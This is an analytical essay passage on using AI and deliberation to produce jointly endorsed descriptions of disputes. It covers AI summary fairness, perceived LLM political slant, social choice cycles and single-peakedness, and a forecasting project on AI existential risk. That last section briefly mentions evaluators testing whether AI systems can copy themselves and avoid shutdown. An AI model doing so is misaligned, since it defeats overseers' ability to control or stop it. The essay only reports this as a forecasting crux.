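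Using AI may also keep people away from deliberations. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, so some people may have declined to take part for the same reason.

One follow-up paper, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), describes a system that searches for wording to improve the fit for whichever participant the statement suits least. It uses scenarios from the Habermas Machine data, but a language model scores the fit by how predictable the statement is, given each person's opinion. No participant rated the statements, so the results don't show that the least satisfied person would be happier with them.

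*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people send AI representatives to deliberate for them, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion takes a lot of time. The representatives might produce good drafts, but a representative's approval would be a prediction of its owner's view, and the owner might disagree after reading the text.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine could highlight areas of dissent if its instructions were changed. The machine's developers similarly suggest output of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", though they have not reported testing this. A test would have to ask participants a new question, whether the text is fair to everyone, because the machine learned from ratings of agreement and quality.

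### Summaries of thousands of opinions

A summary of public comments is closer to a description of a dispute, because it has to cover people who disagree. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu and colleagues collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models summarised them in batches of various sizes, producing 750 summaries.

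Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers. These raters had an advantage over detached judges because they had views on the question, but the summaries they rated were of other people's opinions. If a rater found her view missing, the model might have left it out, or it might not have been among the opinions the model was given.

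Zhu and colleagues also asked general-purpose language models to rate the same summaries. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.4 with people's ratings on any dimension, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A smaller model that the researchers trained on the human ratings did better, at about 0.48 overall, but that is still only a moderate correlation. A developer who relies on AI judges may therefore think a summary is fair when the people concerned would not.

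To look more closely at minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model scored lower on representing the people who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the raters' original five-point scale.

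People can be wrong about whether their opinion is unusual, so the researchers also used software to find opinions unlike the rest, such as one person's view that tariffs would help restart conversations about race. These opinions also scored lower, by 0.03 or 0.04 on average, although the people who held them were hardly ever the ones who considered their own opinions unusual. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the gap almost vanished.

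The pattern is consistent, but these scores come from a model the researchers trained, which might give low marks to unusual or hesitant opinions even when a summary covers them. Asking the 1,000 people to judge the summaries themselves would have settled this.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked for omissions in AI summaries of European Parliament debates. They had five models summarise 50 debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared this with the original speech.

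Asking each side whether a description is fair catches mistakes that ordinary scoring misses. In a toy debate about office spending on doughnuts, a standard similarity measure gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions and 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase, though the speakers would have preferred the paraphrase.

Cunningham and colleagues found three kinds of unequal treatment:

- **Speaking order.** Models tended to neglect people who spoke in the middle of a debate. The problem was mildest in GPT-5, while two small models ignored many of these speakers completely.
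- **Language.** Summaries represented English speakers more faithfully than speakers of less widely used languages, even when the models worked from official English translations.
- **Party.** Several models, especially the Claude models, covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more fully. The difference came from leaving out more of what other parties said, not from inventing things.

Telling the models to give equal attention to every speaker made no significant difference to the speaking-order problem. Summarising each speech separately, then combining the results by theme, reduced it substantially but did not remove the other two problems. This is a good reason to summarise each group's statements in the Bloomfield dispute separately before any model writes the joint description.

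No speaker or party assessed these summaries. Fuller coverage is also not always better, since a party might prefer one accurate sentence on its main point to a paragraph on minor ones.

### Both sides may see bias against them

Partisans might reject even an accurate and complete description as unfair. In 1985 the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed students television news reports about the massacre of Palestinian civilians in Beirut in 1982. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports favoured the Arab side, and pro-Arab students thought the same reports favoured Israel. Psychologists call this the *hostile media effect*. Each side also expected the reports to make neutral viewers think worse of it. The two sides disagreed about what they had seen, with each noticing more unfavourable references to itself.

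So when both sides reject a description, this proves neither that it is unfair nor that it is balanced. A text can be wrong about every side, though journalists sometimes take complaints from both as a compliment. To tell the difference, the council could ask each objector to mark a sentence and suggest a replacement. Someone can check a complaint such as "You left out the wet season", but not a general feeling that the text leans towards the greenies.

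Partisans sometimes see the same bias. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, without telling them which model had written each answer. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports 180,126 assessments. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they saw nearly every model's answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

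The hostile media effect alone would not produce this result, because it would lead Democrats to see a slant to the right. The agreement between the parties suggests that something in the answers gave both the same impression. It does not show that the answers were inaccurate, since people can see a political slant in a plain statement of fact. The researchers also caution that perceived slant is only one way to evaluate a model.

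Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking may be out of date.

Westwood and his colleagues then instructed the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, and people saw them as less slanted. The change was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The instruction is an easy way to improve answers to questions that depend on values, where a one-sided answer is hard to justify. On a question of fact, though, the added ambivalence could create false balance.

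The comparisons were between answers to political questions, not accounts of a dispute the readers were involved in. But they suggest that a council should test a draft with both camps before publishing it, since readers may agree that it is slanted even when its author cannot see this.

### Tests of even-handedness

Developers run their own tests, which mostly check whether a model treats requests from the two sides alike. In November 2025 Anthropic published one that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask for an essay defending one party's health policy and another defending the other party's. A Claude model then judged whether the tested model had answered both prompts equally thoroughly and willingly. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5, and 66% for Llama 4.

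OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Another model graded the answers for signs of bias. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 answers showed signs of bias.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with what Westwood and his colleagues found, but the two measured different things. OpenAI's grader checked for specific faults, while the American respondents reported an overall impression. An answer can have none of the listed faults and still seem slanted because of which argument comes first.

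Both companies' tests depend on AI graders. Zhu and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about such graders, at least for summaries, and an independent audit is another. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model that makes these mistakes is a poor choice as the only judge of whether a description is balanced.

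The paired tests are still useful, because a model that writes a weak case for one side will probably describe that side badly. But writing two good essays is easier than writing one account that both sides would accept. The tests would not show whether a model habitually lists options by access, or whether it prints the cost of a road beside the residents' rates.

### Whether the acceptance is informed

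A group may accept a description without understanding the other side any better. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments often reported learning about other viewpoints, but reporting this is easier than demonstrating it. None of these studies had opposed groups rate a full description of their own dispute and then show what they had learned from it.

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding check called the *ideological Turing test*. A person answers questions as though they belonged to the other side, and judges try to tell the answers from those of real members. After reading the description, some Pragmatists could each write a paragraph in favour of closing the road. The council would mix these with paragraphs by real Preservationists and ask other Preservationists to pick out the real ones. If the judges did no better than guessing, the Pragmatists would pass.

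This test is stricter than Rapoport's rule, because the judges don't know whose work they are reading and have no reason to be polite. Participants would have to write without a chatbot, since one can produce a convincing Preservationist paragraph in seconds. The test also depends on writing skill, so a resident who understands her opponents perfectly may still be bad at sounding like them.

Prediction is easier to score. The council could ask each group to guess how the others would answer 20 questions. For example, Pragmatists might guess that 20% of Preservationists accept that residents need access to shops, when the real figure is 90%, an error of 70 points. If people who had read the description were off by 15 points, and similar people who had not read it were off by 60, the readers would have learned something from the description. A third set of people could read each side's original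 statements instead, to test whether the description helps more than the statements it was based on.

Neither test detects when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. To find such cases, the council could ask the groups what each line commits them to, such as whether "differ over how to manage the Track" still allows for closing it, and rewrite any line they read differently.

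People can also do well on all of these tests and still think the other side's values are illegitimate. A campaigner may study her opponents closely to beat them. The council would have to ask about legitimacy separately, and it should expect some people to answer that they object to the other side because they understand it very well.

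## What agreement on the structure changes

Suppose every group in the Bloomfield dispute has endorsed the same description and understands what the others meant by signing it. The residents still have to decide what to do about the road and live near one another. Dryzek and Niemeyer expect meta-consensus to help with the decision, because they think it makes voting less arbitrary. It might also improve the residents' relations, if people fear their opponents partly because they misjudge them.

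### A vote that goes round in circles

Three invented residents rank three of the options for the Track.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Close | Stabilise | Seal |
| Ed | Stabilise | Seal | Close |
| Fay | Seal | Close | Stabilise |

Closing the road beats stabilising it by two votes to one, because Dora and Fay both prefer closing. Stabilising beats sealing by the same margin, with the votes of Dora and Ed, and sealing beats closing, with the votes of Ed and Fay. Social choice theorists call this a *majority cycle*, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. There is no *Condorcet winner* here, meaning an option that beats every other option in one-to-one votes.

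In a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the chair starts with closing against stabilising, closing wins and then loses to sealing. If she starts with stabilising against sealing, the final result is closing. If she starts with sealing against closing, the final result is stabilising. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that problems like this leave majority decisions without much meaning.

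The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences prevent cycles. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Here the line runs from least access to most: close, stabilise, seal. Dora and Ed have single-peaked preferences on this line, but Fay does not, because she likes both ends better than the middle. If she ranked sealing first, stabilising second and closing last, stabilising would beat each of the other options by two to one.

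Black's result holds for any odd number of voters and any number of options, as long as everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. If the voters are ordered by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left. She prefers her favourite to that option, and so does everyone whose favourite is at the same point or further right, because the option on the left is further from their own favourites. Together they are a majority. The same reasoning works for options to the right, so the middle voter's favourite wins every pairwise vote.

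With three options, a line works only if nobody ranks the middle one last. Each option is the last choice of one of the original three residents, so no arrangement of the line would work for them.

Single-peaked preferences also reduce the incentive to exaggerate, which was a problem when groups rated drafts. Hervé Moulin, another economist, proved in 1980 that if a group adopts the middle favourite, nobody can gain by lying. Suppose Fay has changed her ranking, so that stabilising is the middle favourite. Dora has truthfully said she wants the road closed, so she cannot move the result any closer to that by exaggerating. If she pretended to want it sealed, the group would seal it, which she likes least.

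### From a shared question to an ordered vote

Black's theorem does not explain why people's preferences would line up. List proposed that deliberation can bring this about, through what he and others call *meta-agreement*, a form of preference meta-consensus in which people see an issue along the same dimension. His hypothesis has three parts:

1. Discussion leads people to settle on one dimension as the one that matters, such as access.
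2. It leads them to agree on where each option lies along that dimension.
3. It leads each person to pick a favourite point and to like options less the further they are from it.

List treats the second part as mostly a matter of fact and the third as a matter of rationality. He considers the first by far the hardest, because people have to agree on which value or trade-off the decision is about. But the hypothesis does not require everyone to comply. He cites older studies that found a consistent majority ranking is likely if about three quarters of people, or even fewer, fit the same line.

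The Bloomfield jury offers little support. Nine of the 12 jurors had single-peaked rankings on the access line before they met, and ten did afterwards. Niemeyer and Dryzek accept that this figure alone does not suggest much of an increase. But two other orderings, which fitted three and two jurors at the start, each fitted ten at the end. They take this as a sign that the jurors had come to see the choice as one between closure and everything else.

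A simpler explanation is that the jurors' rankings were very similar. By the end, eight jurors ranked bitumen last, upgrading fourth and stabilising third, and differed only over whether closure or the status quo should come first. Rankings this similar will fit several orderings of the options along a line, regardless of what the jurors think the question is.

The jury also had no cycle to escape, since a majority vote would have produced a clear winner both before and after the four days. The jurors' published rankings show that stabilising would have beaten every other option beforehand, and closure would have lost to every other option. Afterwards, closure would have beaten them all, most narrowly the status quo, by seven to five.

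### Thirteen issues in nine polls

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the hypothesis on a larger scale, using nine weekend-long deliberative polls. Six were about electricity in Texas. The other three concerned the Australian referendum on a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and an airport and the sharing of property taxes around New Haven, Connecticut. The polls asked people to rank options on 13 issues in total.

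The researchers found the line that suited the most participants and recorded the share who fitted it:

S = (participants whose rankings fit the best line) / (all participants)

A score of 1 means everyone fits. If nobody is indifferent between options, the lowest possible score for *k* options is 2^(k−1)/k!, which is two thirds for three options, one third for four and about 0.13 for five.

S rose by 0.10 on average. List and colleagues expected a smaller effect on prominent issues, which people had already discussed a lot in everyday life. They also split participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly after the weekend, although only ten issues had enough factual questions for this.

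| Prominence of the issue | Issues | Average S before | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (energy policies, tax sharing) | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate (energy goals) | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High (referendum, monarchy, airport) | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The largest rise was on sharing property taxes, from 0.52 to 0.80. The four options there ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so a common line was easy to find. New Haven also provided the best evidence that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed taxes first, and each group's rankings on taxes came to fit a common line largely or entirely while that group was discussing taxes.

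List and colleagues found that participants' first choices became less concentrated on nine of the 13 issues, so people did not simply come to want the same thing. This is the clearest evidence in the field that a group can agree more about the question while agreeing less about the answer. It is much better evidence than Bloomfield, where agreement on both increased together.

It is less clear that the participants had reached a shared understanding. List and colleagues acknowledge that people might copy a ranking from politicians they identify with, whose rankings may line up for reasons the public never considers. They argue against this by pointing out that the better informed showed larger gains on all ten issues. That makes copying less likely, but well-informed people may differ from others in many ways, including how closely they follow party politics.

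The starting scores on the three prominent issues were also high partly because each issue had only three options, so S could hardly have been much below 0.67. After rescaling to allow for this, the prominent issues start only slightly ahead of the obscure ones, at about 0.27 against 0.23. It is therefore doubtful that public debate had already had the same effect as deliberation.

As at Bloomfield, all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the weekend, so deliberation did not remove a cycle at the top in any of these groups. It may well have made cycles less likely, since a higher S makes a winner more likely in List and colleagues' simulations. Several scholars think majority cycles are rare in practice anyway, in which case preventing them is a modest benefit. The more noticeable effect was that the winning option changed on eight of the 13 issues.

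### How much people have to share

The philosophers Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello doubt that agreement on a dimension is as easy to reach as its supporters suggest. In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (2012), they work through what people would have to share for their preferences to become single-peaked in the way List's hypothesis describes.

To disagree along a line, people need a value at each end, such as access and protection of the forest. They must agree that the two are opposites, so that any option better for one is worse for the other. They must also mean the same things by "access" and "protection", and agree on how much access and protection each option provides. A single value is not enough, because if everyone on the Track thought that only access mattered, and agreed which options gave more of it, they would all rank the options identically.

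The Optimists would fail this test immediately, because they do not think that access and protection are opposites.

Ottonelli and Porello add that it can be easier to agree on an answer than on the structure of the disagreement. Feminists and liberals of several kinds have supported gender quotas in the name of equality while having very different ideas of what an equal society would look like. If they had first had to agree on one meaning of "equality", they might not have won the quotas. Ottonelli and Porello also object that List's account makes anyone whose preferences are not single-peaked after deliberation look irrational, when she may just have understood the words differently from everyone else. Often nobody can discover such a misunderstanding until people rank the options.

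This is a strong argument against expecting a whole society to share one line on many issues. It is weaker against the polls, where even a partial fit counted as progress. Accepting that an opponent's values are legitimate is another kind of meta-consensus, and it requires none of the conditions on Ottonelli and Porello's list. It is easier to reach, but it helps the vote less because it does not put anyone's preferences in order.

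### Reasonable people who do not fit the line

Even people who share all of this may not have single-peaked preferences. Roy and Abou Zeid point out in *Meta-agreement and Rational Single-Peaked Preferences* (2023) that some goods are worth less together than apart, so it is rational to prefer either one alone to a mixture.

Fay, who ranked stabilising last, could be such a person. She might give a sealed road 10 points for access and none for the forest, a closed road 9 for the forest and none for access, and a stabilised track 3 for each. Her totals are 10, 9 and 6. She accepts that the issue is a trade-off between access and the forest, and she puts the three options in the same order along the line as Dora and Ed. But she thinks a rough track does much of the damage of a sealed road and isn't much use to anyone.

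A defender of List could reply that Fay is judging by something else, perhaps a dislike of half-measures. But this reply is always available, so the hypothesis risks becoming true by definition, since any awkward ranking would prove that the person never agreed on the dimension. Roy and Abou Zeid think that people can agree on which reasons count without agreeing on how to weigh combinations of them. That seems right, and it means that the three residents could agree completely on the description and still be in the cycle they started with.

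Indifference causes another difficulty. A resident may want the road open but not care whether it is a stabilised track or a gravel road. Her preferences then have a flat top, or *plateau*, instead of a peak. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rad and Roy (2021) ran computer simulations of people who revise their rankings after hearing others, and found that deliberation tended to move groups towards such single-plateaued preferences. They argue that a group needs these preferences for a coherent decision once members may express indifference, and that the meta-agreement account does not explain how they would arise. When the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them.

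That last result is worrying, because people in a bitter dispute are biased towards their own opinions. But it depends on the rules the researchers gave their simulated people. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reproduced some of Rad and Roy's results but objected that their model leaves out meta-agreement. In his model, people discuss where candidates stand on the issues as well as whom they prefer, and deliberation reduced cycles. The model also reproduced some of the changes in opinion seen in America in One Room, a large deliberative poll. Neither simulation shows what real opponents would do, but together they suggest that it matters a good deal whether people discuss the structure of the issue or only their conclusions.

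An orderly vote can also leave a group without a reason for its decision. In an example adapted to the Track from *Deliberating about Voting Dimensions* (Porello, 2013), three residents have single-peaked preferences, and stabilising wins the vote. Someone then asks them to vote on the reason for that choice.

| | Better than sealing, because it protects the forest more | Better than closing, because it is fairer to residents | Both |
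|---|---|---|---|
| Wants closure most | Yes | No | No |
| Wants stabilising most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants sealing most | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each reason has majority support, but only one resident accepts both, and both are needed to explain why stabilising is better than the alternatives. If the council announced that the community had chosen stabilising as a fair balance between the forest and the residents, it would be presenting one resident's reasoning as everyone's. The council would do better to publish the vote and the separate reasons.

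### More than one dimension

List acknowledges that many disputes do not fit on one line. Suppose the residents agree that the Track raises the questions of how much access to provide and how much to spend on protecting the forest. They score both from 0 to 10 and consider three plans. One closes the road and spends nothing (0, 0). Another seals it and spends nothing (10, 0). The third improves the track and sets up a large conservation fund (5, 9).

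Each of three more invented residents has a favourite combination, and prefers whichever plan is closest to it.

| Resident | Favourite (access, spending) | Distance to closed road | Distance to sealed road | Distance to track and fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | (4, 0) | **4.0** | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Hugh | (8, 4) | 8.9 | **4.5** | 5.8 |
| Iris | (3, 6) | 6.7 | 9.2 | **3.6** |

Gita and Iris prefer the closed road to the sealed one. Gita and Hugh prefer the sealed road to the track and fund. Hugh and Iris prefer the track and fund to the closed road. The majority preferences form a cycle again, although all three people agree on both dimensions and on where every plan lies. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in the 1970s that with two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any combination to any other, if someone chooses the sequence carefully.

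An agreed description offers one way out here, because it separates the two questions. The residents could vote first on access, where the middle favourite is 4, and then on spending, where the middle favourite is also 4. The result is a limited track with a moderate fund. This works if people's views on access don't depend on how much the council spends on the forest, but they may well do. Another plan could also still beat this one, since Gita and Hugh would both prefer access of 6 and spending of 2 and could outvote Iris to get it. The separate votes give the residents a result they can settle on, but they have to agree to respect it.

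### When there is nothing to misunderstand

In some disputes, one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose three people must divide 100 units of money by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. They start with (50, 50, 0). The first and third people both get more under (60, 0, 40), so it wins. The second and third then get more under (0, 40, 60), so that wins next. But the first and second both get more under (50, 50, 0), so the group votes to return to the original division.

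All three people could endorse the same description of the dispute ("We each want more, and there are 100 units") and pass any test of whether they understand their opponents. An equal split would not end the cycle, since two people can always take the third person's share and divide it between them. More deliberation might persuade them to care about fairness, but that would change what they want rather than improve their description of the dispute.

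The description is still useful because it shows that no survey or expert report will settle the matter. The three can stop commissioning them and choose a procedure. They could draw lots, take turns, appoint an arbitrator, or require unanimity for any departure from an equal split. Each procedure favours somebody once people know where they stand, and a person who expects to be in the winning majority has no reason to give up majority rule. So the best time to agree on a procedure is before anyone knows who will benefit from it. As Young argued, people can agree on procedures without sharing an understanding of the conflict.

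The Track is partly a dispute of this sort, since one road cannot be both open and closed. An honest description might even sharpen the conflict, because a group hoping for a solution that suits everyone would learn that there isn't one.

### Two months of arguing about AI risk

One might still expect people who understand their disagreement to move closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, tried to make this happen in a dispute over whether AI will destroy humanity. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

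The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Of its 22 participants, 11 were concerned about the risk and 11 were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts on AI or its risks, while the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2023, both groups read background material, wrote out their arguments, and debated online and in video calls. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project.

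| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The "severe harm" in the last row also includes a large fall in population or very low well-being.

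The concerned group's forecast fell by a fifth, but many participants did not attribute the change to arguments they heard in the project. At the end, the two groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so a lack of understanding does not seem to explain the gap.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, like copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. A demonstration would worry the sceptics, who did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, and years of progress without one would somewhat reassure the concerned. Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage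 point of a gap of roughly 20.

Good cruxes are rare partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She thinks a crux is equally likely to turn out yes or no, and would move to 30% after a yes and 10% after a no. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of a yes at 10%, and would move to 1% after a yes and 0% after a no. The gap between them is 19.9 points now, and would be 29 points after a yes and 10 after a no. An outsider who averages their probabilities of a yes would put it at 30%, and so should expect a gap of 0.3 × 29 + 0.7 × 10 = 15.7 points.

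If the two had agreed about how likely a yes was, the expected gap would not have shrunk, because each person's forecast already allows for both answers in proportion to how likely they think each one is. Even a question that matters enormously to both sides can therefore be expected to bring them closer only if they also disagree about its answer. In this example, a yes would drive them further apart, because it would alarm the concerned forecaster much more than the sceptic.

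Most of the disagreement was about things no one can check by 2030. The groups differed over how long it would take AI to far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also differed over who had the burden of proof. The most informative questions for one group were often not the most informative for the other.

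The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and no comparison group, so it cannot show what adversarial collaboration usually does. The sceptics and the concerned also differed in training as well as opinion, so part of the disagreement may have been between generalists and specialists. But the project gave understanding alone a good chance to produce convergence, because the participants were able, paid attention for weeks and were willing to be persuaded. Even under these conditions, they mostly were not persuaded.

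The project was still useful because it showed that the sceptics were as confident as the other group that very powerful AI would arrive this century. An outsider might have thought that they did not believe in it. The final row of the table also suggests that the two groups' long-run fears are much closer than their forecasts for 2100. A government could use these findings even if nobody's forecast changes.

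### Correcting false beliefs about opponents

The forecasters began with a fairly good idea of what their opponents thought, which most people in political disputes lack. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood, in *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), found that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did, and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when about 6% were. People who learned the real figures saw the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

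False beliefs about an opponent's intentions are probably more dangerous. Joseph Mernyk, Sophia Pink and colleagues found in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022) that Republicans and Democrats both overestimated the other side's support for political violence by 245% to 442%. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. In the second experiment, the correction still had a detectable effect on support for violence about a month later.

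Those effects are large for a few sentences of information, but they are relative to a low starting level, so the change in points was much smaller. The starting level is also uncertain. Sean Westwood and colleagues argued in the same year that surveys overstate Americans' support for political violence because the questions are vague and some respondents are not paying attention.

In 2020, Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara studied a milder belief. Their participants overestimated how much the other party would dislike their own side's proposals. Telling them the truth made them less likely to think their opponents were only trying to obstruct. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using whatever political division mattered locally, and found broadly the same thing. This replication is the best reason to think the effect is real and not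 peculiar to the United States.

Nicholas Dias, Westwood and colleagues tested corrections about opponents' support for democracy and for violence again in 2024, and concluded in their paper's title that the method is "not effective at treating democratic ills". Jan Voelkel and colleagues, however, compared 25 treatments among 32,059 Americans and reported the same year that correcting misperceptions was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. Other treatments, such as stories about likeable people on the other side, worked best at reducing dislike of the other party.

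These results are hard to reconcile completely. The treatments differed in wording and in how much false belief there was to correct, and most studies measured survey answers given minutes after the treatment. A fair reading is that corrections reliably give people a more accurate picture of their opponents, often make them less suspicious, and have an uncertain effect on what they are prepared to do. Even if corrections made people like the other side more, that would not show that they change what people are prepared to do. In an earlier set of experiments with 8,385 people, Voelkel and colleagues reduced partisans' dislike of each other without making them less willing to support undemocratic acts.

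Corrections also help only when the truth is better than people fear. In the Colorado dialogue on HIV, some of the Christians really had campaigned against gay rights, so an accurate description could not have reassured the activists on this point.

### Knowing what opponents think, and signing the same account

In these experiments, people learned a fact about the other side from a researcher or a survey. None involved opponents endorsing anything together. So any benefit from the corrections requires people to trust the source, but it doesn't require a jointly endorsed description. A council that wanted only this benefit could survey residents and publish the results.

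Endorsement might have effects that statistics alone do not. Suppose a Pragmatist has read that 90% of Preservationists accept the residents' need for access. If the best-known Preservationist in the district then signs a statement to that effect, he learns that she is willing to say so in front of her own side, even though it does her some harm. Her signature also lets people hold her to the statement, and he may trust the text more because his opponents did not write it alone.

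Asking opponents to sign a shared description of their disagreement could also make things worse. They may argue over a clause they would otherwise never have noticed, and a group that refuses to sign may look more hostile than it is. If a group signs in exchange for a concession, the other side will treat the signature as a bargaining move and learn very little from it.

The two effects are possible to separate. Researchers could take people from both camps in a real dispute and divide them at random into four sets:

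| | Not told who endorsed it | Told that both sides endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads a neutral history of the road** | Comparison group | Effect of endorsement alone |
| **Reads the description of the dispute** | Effect of an accurate picture | Both effects together |

For this to be honest, people from both sides would have to actually endorse both texts. Some months later, the researchers could check how accurately each group described its opponents, how much it trusted them, and whether it would accept a decision that went against it. Another group could help draft the texts, since agreeing on a text may change people more than reading it does.

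The existing cases do not separate these effects. In Colorado, the long talks, the acceptance of opposing values and the signed text happened together, so no one can say which made the recommendations possible. The forecasters understood one another's arguments and hardly changed their minds, but nobody asked them to sign a common account of the dispute, and the researchers wrote the report that describes it.
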